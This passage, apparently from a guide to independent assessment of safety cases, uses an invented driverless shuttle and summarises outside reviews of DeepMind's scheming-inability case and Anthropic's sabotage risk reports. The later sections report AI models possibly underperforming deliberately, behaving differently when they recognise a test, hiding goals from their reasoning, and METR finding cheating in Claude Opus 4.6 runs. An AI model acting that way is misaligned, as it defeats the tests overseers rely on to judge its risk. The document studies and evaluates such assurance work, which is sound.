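Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29 per cent of audits, and many of the false readings were just below it. Under the new system, the rate of false reports was 23 percentage points lower, at about 6 per cent, a fall of 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. When Duflo and colleagues compared each auditor's reports under the two systems, the improvement remained, so it doesn't seem to have come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The plants under the new system also reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest made the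 largest cuts.

The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

The finding about incentives probably also applies to safety cases. A developer that can choose, pay and dismiss its assessor has the same power over them as a Gujarat plant had over its auditor, and this may affect an external assessor more than an internal one with a secure job. The university's arrangement for the shuttle removes most of that power, since the developer neither selects nor pays the assessment team.

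Repeat checks can be applied to only part of a safety case. A second team could repeat a fifth of the shuttle's braking tests, or ask again for the minutes of the hazard workshop. For 15 of the shuttle's 40 requirements, however, the developer has to argue a point. If a second assessor disagrees about one of those arguments, no measurement can settle who is right, so it would be unfair to dock the first assessor's pay. An accident might eventually show that an assessor was wrong, but accidents are too rare and come too late to be used to measure assessors' accuracy.

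Random assignment requires enough auditors who can do the same job. Gujarat had enough, but perhaps only two or three firms could assess a driverless shuttle, and one of them might have worked for its developer.

The experiment also dealt mainly with honesty. Gujarat's auditors could evidently take accurate readings, because their readings improved when the incentives changed. An honest and well-paid assessor who visits the shuttle's loop in June can still fail to think of wet leaves. In the Nimrod case, QinetiQ was advising the ministry's project team, not BAE Systems, and still didn't read the reports, so a different customer would not have been enough.

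### Auditors for AI developers

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

An embedded evaluator could have an internal assessor's access while pursuing a career outside the company. Their independence would depend largely on who selects and pays them, and whether the company can remove them. Working alongside the developer's staff every day may also weaken their judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. In their own study, however, auditors reported more truthfully when the incentives changed.

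On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so violating it, for example by dismissing an auditor after a critical report, is not in itself illegal.

A registry of AI auditors, the subject of California's AB 1405, could help customers find out who offers this work, but relying on registration alone would be a mistake. Under Gujarat's old audit system, auditors already needed certification and plants that failed to submit an audit risked closure, yet more than a quarter of the audits contained a false report of compliance.

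## What an independent assessor needs and how the evidence is checked

The team the university appointed to assess the invented shuttle starts work on 3 August, about eight weeks before the decision. The July reviewer saw only the argument and the trace table, but this team can ask for all the material they are based on.

### What the developer has to supply

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists what AI developers should give outside reviewers. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote the list after reviewing a published case with little help from its developer. Most of it would suit any system. This table adapts it to the shuttle and adds the trace table and access to staff.

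| What the developer supplies | For the invented shuttle | What the assessor can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| The decision the case supports | Whether to carry passengers with no driver from 1 October | Decide how strong the evidence has to be |
| The exact version of the system | Software 3.2, brake controller revision D | Tell which test results apply |
| A model of the system and its environment | A diagram of the shuttle, the loop and the control room, showing who can stop the shuttle and how | Tell which parts and people the claims cover |
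| The hazard and risk analysis | Hazard log and failure analysis | Look for kinds of harm that the argument omits |
| The trace table | All 40 rows, with page numbers | Find the evidence for a claim without a long search |
| Raw evidence | Braking and detection logs for every run | Check the figures in the summaries |
| Known doubts | The developer's column of objections | Start with the claims the developer trusts least |
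| Access to staff | Brake engineers and control-room operators | Find out whether people work as the documents describe |

The decision matters because evidence that is good enough for one purpose can be too weak for another. If the university only wanted to run the shuttle with a safety driver on board, it could accept more doubt about the detection software.

The model of the system defines what "the shuttle" includes. If claim B depends on an operator pressing a remote stop button, the operator is part of the system, and the assessor needs to know how many shuttles each operator watches. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues want AI developers to state whether a safety case covers only the AI model or also its tools, memory, monitors and human overseers. Tests of a model on its own may reveal little about what it can do with tools.

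Raw evidence can answer questions that a summary leaves open. According to the shuttle's braking report, the brakes engage within 0.4 seconds. If that were the average, roughly half the runs would have been slower, but the logs show that it was the slowest of 50 runs. They also show that the shuttle carried sandbags weighing as much as a full load of passengers. For tests of an AI model, the equivalent material includes the prompts, the pass mark and the reason for choosing it, and any precautions against the model deliberately underperforming.

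The team should work out how the system could cause harm before reading all this material. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that reviewers start this way, each working alone, and only then compare notes with each other and the developer. A reviewer who starts with the developer's hazard log will probably check whether its entries are correct, and may not think about which entries are missing.

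If something on the list is missing, the team should ask for it before examining the evidence in detail. A week spent on detection logs may be wasted if the team doesn't know which version of the software produced them.

### Planning the assessment

The ISA Working Group divides an assessment into five tasks: understand its scope and context, choose a strategy, gather evidence, form a judgement, and manage the outcomes. Its *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016) covers what the assessor should settle beforehand.

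The scope specifies which version of the safety case is under assessment. Assessors may comment on drafts, but their opinion applies to the final version. The team assessing the shuttle reads version 0.8 in August, while the developer is still closing two gaps and preparing tests. Under the plan, the developer has until 18 September to submit the final version.

The ISA Working Group bases the assessment strategy on how likely the safety case is to contain errors that matter and how much harm the system could do at worst. Assessors shouldn't use the developer's claimed risk, because a serious error may have made it look too small. An assessor who trusted that figure would check the case lightly and could miss the error. Inexperienced developers make mistakes because the work is unfamiliar, and experienced ones can become complacent, so neither automatically gets a light check.

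Assessors can check some parts of a safety case more rigorously than others. The team assessing the shuttle plans to examine braking much more closely than the record of who attended the hazard workshop. It must decide how many parts of the argument to cover and how far down to follow each one. If the developer's evidence isn't detailed enough for the planned check, that is a weakness in the safety case and doesn't justify a shallower check.

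Gathering evidence depends on the developer delivering documents on time. The ISA Working Group recommends firm dates, an allowance for delays and holidays, and a list of what could go wrong if the client is late. For the shuttle, the biggest such risk is a delay to the part-failure tests for claim B2, due on 10 September. Under its plan, the team will report B2 as unverified if the results arrive after 18 September. This is easier to agree on in August, before any results are late.

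The plan also covers how the team will reach its judgement and handle the findings. The client can comment on a draft report but can't veto it or require changes. DE&S expects auditors to log every issue they raise and track it until it is resolved. Some findings will change the plan, since weak evidence for a claim gives the team a reason to examine the other evidence for that claim more closely.

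### Records, interviews and repeated analysis

Records are the natural place to check whether an activity took place. According to NZTA, New Zealand's rail regulator, a safety assessment is also meant to confirm that an operator does what its safety case describes. To confirm this, an assessor usually has to talk to people and watch them work.

The shuttle's weather rules require an operator to suspend the service when a sensor measures visibility below 100 metres. When the assessor asks an operator how she decides, she says she stops the shuttle when she can't see the library from the window. Her method may work well, but the safety case doesn't cover it, and nobody would have found it in the records. Interviews can mislead too, so DE&S wants auditors to use observation, measurements or records to verify what people tell them. The assessor therefore compares the control-room log with the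 sensor readings for the foggy days in March.

Repeating an analysis takes longer, so the assessor should reserve it for results that matter a great deal. The ISA Working Group contrasts lighter and more rigorous checks, including these:

| What the assessor is checking | Lighter check | More rigorous check |
|---|---|---|
| A calculation | Is the answer plausible? | Repeat it, try a different method, and vary the inputs |
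| A test | Are the results plausible? | Assess whether the test applies, what it covered, and how people ran it |
| Validity of evidence | Is it plausible? | Compare it with independent data for the same environment |
| A document | Is it credible? | Have several people read it systematically |

Repeating the calculation of the shuttle's stopping distance takes a minute and gives 7 metres again. Varying the inputs is more informative. The shuttle must stop within 8 metres, so at 5 metres a second the brakes could engage up to 0.2 seconds later without exceeding the limit. If the shuttle's speed sensor reads low, every calculation from its logs will repeat the error, so the assessor could also measure the stopping distance from video, which doesn't rely on the sensor.

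An assessor may also attend a test of a system whose failure could kill someone. The ISA Working Group treats attendance as only part of checking the test, because the assessor may also need to review the test's objectives, specification and environment. For example, watching ten successful stopping tests reveals little if the engineers chose only easy situations.

DE&S also mentions "vertical slices", in which the assessor follows one subject through every level of the work. For the shuttle, the team could start with the hazard log's entry on failing to detect a child, then follow it to the design requirement, the detection test, the software version and the instructions for cleaning the sensors. Each document might be fine on its own, yet the cleaning instructions might omit the sensor the test depended on.

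### Tests for one item of evidence

Whatever the method, an assessor can ask four questions about each item of evidence.

An assessor needs to check whether the evidence concerns the current version of the system. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives the example of a test oracle, which is whatever engineers use to decide whether software has passed a test. The developer has thoroughly checked the oracle against the previous version of a system, but some requirements have changed since then. Bloomfield and Rushby give this evidence no value without more information about the changes. The developer can recover some of the value by showing which parts the changes didn't affect.

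An assessor checks whether the evidence is relevant to the claim it is meant to support. Hawkins and Kelly's *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance* describes what each kind of evidence can miss. Tests may not cover enough cases, and an analysis depends on the assumptions in its model. Reviewers can find errors only in what someone has documented. Experience from earlier use may come from a different environment. A developer may therefore need several kinds of evidence for one claim.

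Hawkins and Kelly consider the independence and competence of the people who produced the evidence, the method they used, the checks on their work, and the tools. They expect experts and an audit by a separate organisation for the most critical software, but accept a supervised practitioner and no independent audit for the least critical.

**Could the result have been different?** If a dangerous shuttle would have passed a test as easily as a safe one, passing that test is not evidence that the shuttle is safe. This question is the easiest to forget because the report on such a test can still be accurate and complete.

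### Strength as a likelihood ratio

The fourth question has a mathematical form. The likelihood ratio of a test result is the probability of getting that result if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false:

likelihood ratio = P(result | claim true) ÷ P(result | claim false)

The odds on the claim after the test are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Suppose an assessor thinks a claim about the shuttle is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1. In an easy test, the shuttle would pass with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.6 if it were false, so the ratio for a pass is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. After a pass, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the probability that the claim is true is 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 60 per cent.

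In a hard test, a safe shuttle has a 0.9 probability of passing and an unsafe one has a 0.05 probability. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18. If the shuttle was equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the test, a pass raises the probability that it is safe to 18 ÷ 19, or about 95 per cent. A safe shuttle is as likely to pass the hard test as the easy one, so the hard test is stronger evidence only because an unsafe shuttle would probably fail it.

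A second test adds less if it resembles the first. If the engineers repeat the easy test the next day, whatever let an unsafe shuttle pass the first time will probably do so again. The probability of a second pass might then be 0.98 if the shuttle is safe and 0.95 if it is unsafe, so another pass would raise confidence in the claim from 60 to only about 61 per cent. A pass on a different surface, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, would raise it from 60 to about 77 per cent. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that further evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the first evidence alone, but not if the claim is also true.

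### Why the numbers are hard to defend

The assessor has to estimate the 0.6 by imagining shuttles for which the claim is false, which could include one that stops 10 centimetres too late and one that never brakes. If the assessor chose 0.3 instead, a pass in the easy test would put the claim's probability at 75 per cent. The starting probability is also a judgement, and an assessor who began at 10 per cent would reach only 67 per cent after the hard test.

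Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues compared likelihoods in their own review using five verbal categories, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They reported no numerical estimates because the probabilities were highly subjective and the items of evidence overlapped. The two reviewers who did this work found that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, although the ratings weren't directly useful.

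The difficulty grows when such estimates are combined across a whole case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues studied a fragment of an AI safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95 per cent confident in the fragment's main claim, they needed about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. They doubt that anyone could justify such high figures, especially for predictions. Their calculation treats the components as independent, and a claim with several different lines of support might not need such high confidence in each one.

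Practitioners are also sceptical of numerical methods. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people who had worked on real cases. Their most common methods for gaining confidence were review by colleagues, looking for defeaters and comparison with checklists. Barrett, Fox and colleagues counted 13 interviewees with negative views of numerical methods and one with a positive view. The interviewers recruited through their own professional networks, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

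Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the published examples of several numerical methods. According to Diemert and colleagues, they mostly couldn't, or found that the methods gave implausible answers.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues propose having language models act as a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities, partly because other people could repeat the procedure. Being able to repeat it would make the estimates easier to inspect, but they could still be wrong in the same way each time.

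Bloomfield and Rushby generally advise against putting numbers on these probabilities and suggest "low", "medium" and "high" instead. That seems sensible for the shuttle. The assessor should still ask how likely an unsafe shuttle would be to pass each test, and write down the answer with a reason that the developer can dispute.

### Checking 12 items or all 24

In the invented shuttle's trace table, 24 claims rest on existing evidence. The team counts the evidence for each claim as one item, draws 12 of the 24 items at random, and applies the four questions to each. Three of the 12 don't support their claims. The team then checks the other 12 and finds two more that don't.

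| Claim | Evidence | Why it doesn't support the claim | Found in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3. The test track matches the loop in asphalt, slope and wetness | Braking report; survey of the loop, 9 June | The survey shows the loop only in June | First 12 |
| A4. The shuttle detects a crouching person 15 metres away | Detection tests | The engineers tested software 3.0 and have since retrained the detection system | First 12 |
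| A5. The shuttle stops for a person who steps out from behind a van | 40 test runs, all passed | A run counted as a pass if the shuttle was stationary at the end, and the safety driver stopped it at the end of every run | First 12 |
| B3. An engineer outside the brake team has reviewed the failure analysis | Signed review sheet | The signature is that of the engineer who wrote the analysis | Other 12 |
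| C2. Control-room staff know when to suspend the service | Training records | The course covered the radio but not the weather rules | Other 12 |

None of these problems shows that a claim is false. The shuttle may stop well for people who step out from behind vans, but the 40 runs are not evidence that it does. Their likelihood ratio is 1, because any shuttle with a safety driver would have passed. The training records help to explain why an operator was using the library to judge visibility.

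If the university had paid for only 12 checks, the team might have missed some of these problems. Each item has a 12 in 24 chance of being left out of the sample, so the team would miss any particular bad item half the time. To miss all five, every one of them must fall among the 12 unchecked items. The chance is 12/24 for the first, then 11/23 for the second, and so on:

12/24 × 11/23 × 10/22 × 9/21 × 8/20 ≈ 0.0186, or about 1.9 per cent

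The chance that all five fall within the sample is also 1.9 per cent. Checking half the items is therefore very likely to reveal a problem but very unlikely to find every bad item. Finding three bad items in 12 would suggest about six in 24, close to the true figure of five, but the developer can't fix the ones outside the sample until someone identifies them.

The ISA Working Group considers full coverage typically appropriate for novel or high-risk systems, and with 24 items it is feasible. The random sample was still a useful first step, because the team learned from it early on how far to trust the table.

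The larger a safety case is, the harder it is to avoid sampling. Suppose a case refers to 400 documents, 20 of which are bad, and the assessor checks 60 at random. The chance of missing all 20 is about 3.6 per cent, but if only one document is bad, the chance of missing it is 85 per cent. Random sampling is therefore a good way to judge how careful a developer has been in general, but a poor way to check a claim for which one bad test could lead to someone's death. The assessor should deliberately select the evidence for such claims, but can't use these items to estimate how many of the rest are bad, because they aren't typical.

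These calculations also assume that the assessor recognises a bad item on reading it. If assessors did so only four times in five, they would miss at least one of five bad items about 67 per cent of the time, even after checking all 24. A second, equally good reader whose mistakes were unrelated to the first reader's would cut this to about 18 per cent. Either way, the team has found at least five bad items and can't be certain there are no more.

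### Evidence the assessor may read but not publish

In July, the supplier of the shuttle's brake controllers refused to release its failure data. DE&S notes that an auditor has a right of access to other companies only if the contract provides for it. The developer did not ask for this right when it bought the controllers, so in August it has to ask the supplier to grant access voluntarily. The supplier agrees to let one assessor read the records for revision D at its offices, under a confidentiality agreement that allows the assessor to take notes but not copies.

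The failure rate is low, but most of the recorded failures followed water getting into the controller. The assessor therefore asks the developer for a drawing of the shuttle. A certificate stating that the controller was reliable would not have prompted this request. The drawing confirms that one leak under the shared floor panel could disable both controllers. The team asks for evidence of what happens when both fail at once, since the planned tests won't cover that.

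The team can explain this problem to the university from the drawing without revealing the supplier's figures, but that won't always be possible. The agreement should therefore allow the assessor to warn the university of any danger, and this should be settled before anyone opens a file. An assessor should refuse an agreement that doesn't allow such warnings.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues accept that AI developers may need to redact a published safety case to withhold such things as security settings, monitor designs and proprietary tests. They want developers to state that the withheld evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, let trusted reviewers read it. The more critical the decision, the more access those reviewers need. The argument structure, assumptions, limitations, thresholds and at least some of the evidence should remain public.

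The note that replaces the evidence is more useful if it also identifies who has read the evidence and what support would remain without it. For the invented shuttle, it might read:

> The developer has withheld the supplier's failure records for brake controller revision D, which cover the period up to 30 June. They support claim B4, that each controller fails on no more than one trip in 1,000. The supplier regards them as a trade secret. A member of the university's assessment team read them in full on 20 August and agrees that they support B4. The only other evidence for B4 is the developer's own bench tests.

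Members of the public still can't check the records, but they know whom they are trusting and on which claim. Because the developer disclosed the threshold, they can also argue about whether one failure in 1,000 trips is rare enough.

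## What outside reviews of AI developers' safety cases found

Outside reviewers have published detailed assessments of a Google DeepMind safety case and several Anthropic risk reports. A risk report does much the same job as a safety case, using stated claims and evidence to argue that a risk is low. DeepMind's reviewers worked almost entirely from public documents, while Anthropic's could ask for unpublished evidence.

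### DeepMind's claim and the people who checked it

DeepMind published its case in 2025 to show that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind first argued that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. It would have to be as good as the most skilled humans at acting unnoticed, which DeepMind calls stealth, and have at least basic situational awareness, or knowledge of what it is and where it is running. DeepMind then argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. It supported the first claim with published research and its own analysis of threats, and the second with tests on proxy tasks, which are simplified stand-ins for real situations.

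*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* is dated 27 April 2026. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Their combined expertise covered safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, but some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified what it meant by its top claim before the project started and could comment on a draft near the end.

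The reviewers judged the case by Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and examining safety cases, and by the rules of CAE. Under Assurance 2.0, a case should leave no credible doubt that could change its conclusion. Neither Assurance 2.0 nor CAE is a formal standard with a list of requirements, so the reviewers could not decide whether the case conformed, as the shuttle's assessors can. Bloomfield was one of the reviewers, so the team had an expert in the method, but its favourable opinion of the method is not independent.

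The reviewers were strict. They rated the system as highly critical, using roughly the same factors that ISO 26262 uses for hazards in cars, and set out to show that the model was unsafe to deploy.

### Material that was missing

The reviewers could not tell which decision the case supported. DeepMind cited the case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public summary of the model, which suggests that the case played some part in the release. But DeepMind's later safety framework describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. DeepMind could have settled the question by adding a sentence, without changing the argument.

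DeepMind wrote that the case covered "internal deployment" without explaining who would use the model or for what. The phrase might mean use within DeepMind alone or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services for billions of people. A fuller description could have strengthened or weakened the case.

The paper also had no diagram of the system, so Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues drew their own, which has 11 components. DeepMind tested only one of them, the language model itself. Unlike the missing diagram, which is a gap in the material, the narrow testing weakens the case itself. DeepMind could fix this by testing the whole system or by limiting its claim to the language model.

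DeepMind described three threats: sabotage of code, research and decisions. It did not rate their severity in a structured way or argue that the list was complete. The paper contained no hazard log or target for acceptable risk. The reviewers wrote that if such records existed, they had not had access to them.

DeepMind only loosely defined how long the case was valid. It expected the case to cover immediate successors of the model within four months, but did not tie this to anything measurable. The review came out nearly a year after DeepMind's paper first appeared, too late to affect any decision made in that period.

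### Faults in the argument

Other problems were in the argument itself, so more access would not have fixed them. DeepMind's paper never defined "severe harm", and in other work DeepMind had left society to set the threshold. The reviewers replied that until society agrees on one, the developer has to state which harms its case covers. To continue their review, they defined severe harm themselves as losses above a billion dollars, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

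The top claim was also broader than the argument beneath it. The text is about harm through scheming, but the claim in the diagram covers harm by any route: the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The abstract uses the weaker phrase "almost certainly incapable". Similarly, if the shuttle's developer argued only about collisions, that would not show that the shuttle could not hurt anyone, because its doors could also injure people.

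Several of DeepMind's departures from CAE concerned how it connected its claims. It attached test results directly to claims without explaining why the results supported them. For example, it gave no argument for its claim that the proxy tasks reflect the stealth needed for real scheming. Some of these gaps would be fairly easy to fix if DeepMind had good reasons and only needed to write them down.

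The objection to the either-or step is more serious. The step assumes that severe harm requires both abilities, so that a model lacking one of them cannot cause it, but the reviewers doubted that both were necessary. CAE guidance discourages either-or steps because a convincing case often needs both halves. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind argue that the model lacks both abilities, which would leave some protection if the first step turned out to be wrong.

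The first step depended partly on a comparison with employees. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do so. DeepMind labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found a short paragraph with no worked examples or formal threat modelling, which they considered an intuitive analogy.

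The reviewers then searched public records for counterexamples and found two cases in which people under ordinary oversight caused enormous damage without stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of at least two billion dollars in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars after deploying faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

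The CrowdStrike example is a good rebuttal of DeepMind's claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were also accidents, so they are weaker evidence about deliberate sabotage.

The review lists 20 defeaters, half of which DeepMind had already noted. For instance, DeepMind had acknowledged that it had few human results to compare with the model's, and that companies might oversee AI less strictly than they oversee staff. It still expected the case to hold in the near future. DeepMind deserves credit for recording its doubts, but it still needed to address them, and it neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why that risk was acceptable.

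### How far the tests supported the claim

The reviewers rated the evidence in words, not numbers.

| Ability | Narrow claim | Rating | Broad claim | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate confirmation | It lacks such stealth in deployment | Weak confirmation |
| Situational awareness | Current models do not reliably show the specific behaviours that the tasks measure | Moderate confirmation | They lack basic situational awareness in deployment | Weak confirmation |

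The reviewers thought the tests only weakly supported the broad claims that DeepMind's safety case needs, partly because many of the tests were alike. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness were variations on one task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. They thought only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. A model might also fail a test because it is bad at planning or using tools, which would reveal little about the ability being tested.

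The model might also have deliberately underperformed. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility, but the reviewers found no argument that ruled it out. DeepMind had described its tests in detail and released them publicly. The main problem with this evidence was that the results didn't support a claim as broad as DeepMind's.

Some of the reviewers' criticism would apply to any developer. They note that systems capable of severe harm typically must be shown to have a failure probability of around one in a billion, and that no known method can show this just by observing behaviour from outside. By that measure, every safety case that relies mainly on behavioural tests would fail. The warning about the method is reasonable, but it is weak evidence about the quality of DeepMind's work.

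### A research paper or a basis for deployment

The reviewers held the case to the standard they would expect for a deployment decision, although they weren't sure DeepMind had used it for one. If DeepMind wrote the paper to try out a method, some of the criticism is too harsh, because an exploratory paper doesn't need a full hazard log. The paper would still need to define its main terms, and a reader could fairly object to the gap between its claim and its evidence whatever its purpose.

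Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also praised the case for stating its argument, its dependence on tests and some of its own weak points more explicitly than most public justifications for deploying frontier models. They commended DeepMind for releasing the tests and attributed the shortcomings to the state of the field. A vaguer paper would have given them less to criticise, so their long list of findings doesn't necessarily mean that DeepMind's work was worse than other developers'. The published review does not include a reply from DeepMind.

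The reviewers wrote three counter-cases to show that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they did not conclude that the model was dangerous. The counter-cases objected to DeepMind's use of the tests, its reliance on human oversight, and the lack of any evidence about how the company manages safety.

It is hard to tell how much the formal method contributed. The six reviewers first read the case separately, a week after studying Assurance 2.0 and CAE, and between them noticed many of the main problems straight away. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety assurance noticed more. The later work made the objections more precise and added the counterexamples, but much of it went into reconstructing what DeepMind hadn't supplied. If they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, the reviewers could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material.

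### METR's first review of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had much more contact with Anthropic. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The report was practice for possible future obligations. Anthropic (2025) had determined that the model, Claude Opus 4, was below the capability threshold at which its policy required such a report.

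According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR began work on 20 August and reviewed a final draft that Anthropic shared on 26 October. METR does not say how many hours it spent. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review, sample data from its tests of the model's behaviour, and internal evidence about the capability threshold. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability.

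METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, so that it could compare their accounts with the company's. It interviewed only one before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence, but the design is sensible because employees can't repeat official answers they haven't read.

The checklist led to an important correction. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Rewarding or penalising that reasoning could make it a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An outside reader would have had little chance of finding the error, and Anthropic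 apparently found it only because METR asked.

METR judged each major claim by its own criteria, asking whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. It graded its objections as minor, significant or critical, using "critical" only for those likely to affect the report's main conclusion. It agreed with 14 of the 16 claims it rated and mostly agreed with the other two.

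Three significant issues remained in the final review. METR thought Anthropic was overconfident that a model with harmful goals would reveal them in its written reasoning. It also thought the model might behave differently if it recognised a test, which would weaken Anthropic's evidence of good behaviour. And Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

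An earlier draft of METR's review contained 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version contained 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Some of the remaining issues were new, so METR dropped more of its original objections than the totals show. Anthropic answered some of the objections by revising its report and others in conversation.

METR also found the redactions small and reasonable on balance, and confirmed that Anthropic had marked them all in the public version. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a summary of some of the withheld information about how its models differed. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power it had used for training, which that comparison partly relied on.

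### The review of Claude Opus 4.6

The next review was faster. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR received a draft about Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February, sent back its initial review on 25 February and received a revised report on 3 March. METR again saw the full text, including five passages Anthropic redacted from the public version, as well as a draft internal review. It asked for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points.

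METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though with more reservations. It agreed with 10 of the 15 claims it rated and mostly agreed with 4. It was uncertain about the remaining claim, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR doubted that the tests were sensitive enough, since the model might recognise them as artificial. In its own measurements, METR had also found cheating in 19 of Opus 4.6's runs and 5 of its predecessor's, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

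The other major dispute was about the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with improved tools. But five had initially answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

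Between the two versions of Anthropic's report, METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones. In private answers to METR, Anthropic disclosed that one of its experiments had methodological flaws and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at covertly completing side tasks than its published score indicated. This slightly reassured METR about the model but made it slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments.

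METR was also more confident because people had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about the risk, but Anthropic couldn't have had it when it decided to release the model.

### A conclusion METR accepted for other reasons

METR returned to the same survey in a later paper, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued in that section that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

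The lowest probability an employee could choose on the survey was "<50% chance", so someone who thought the odds were 1 in 100 had to give the same answer as someone who thought they were 49 in 100. Sixteen people choosing that option would be weak evidence that the risk is very low. The survey's title and wording may also have encouraged employees to rule the ability out.

METR also thought the argument had a gap. Anthropic had argued that the model could not fully automate AI research, but a model could speed up research dangerously while people still chose its direction. Improving the survey would not fix this, because the survey addressed a different question.

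In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) objects that Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a negative one. One of the five employees had never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 negative answers and one missing. METR had good access, but its March review repeated the error by stating that all five changed their answers to negative ones. METR found the error only when it examined the survey more closely.

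METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It expected Anthropic to correct the count and published a second version of the review on that assumption.

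Anthropic wrote in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that some external reviewers would see the redacted text and comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August 2026 report but had not, according to thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### Comparing access and results

| Review | Access | Effort | Yardstick | Verdict |
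|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues on DeepMind, April 2026 | Public documents; one clarification before the start | Six people, about four person-months | Assurance 2.0 and CAE | The case has important gaps and does not justify its conclusion as stated |
| METR on Anthropic, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, test samples, checklist answers, one structured interview | About ten weeks; hours not given | METR's own ratings of evidence, reasoning and agreement | Agrees that the risk is very low; finds the evidence sufficient overall |
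| METR on Anthropic, March 2026 | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | About three weeks; hours not given | The same ratings | Agrees that the risk is very low; finds several supporting claims weak |
| METR on Anthropic, May 2026 | Unpublished supplement, survey questions, material from the March review | About seven weeks to the finished drafts; hours not given | The same ratings | Agrees that the risk is very low; finds the report's evidence inadequate |

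The reviewers with more access reached more favourable verdicts, but they were partly answering a different question. METR asked whether it agreed that the risk was low, and could use any evidence it had. DeepMind's reviewers asked whether the safety case justified its conclusion. Despite having more access, METR also found in its May review that the safety case it examined did not justify its conclusion. The results for the two companies are therefore closer than they appear from the verdicts.

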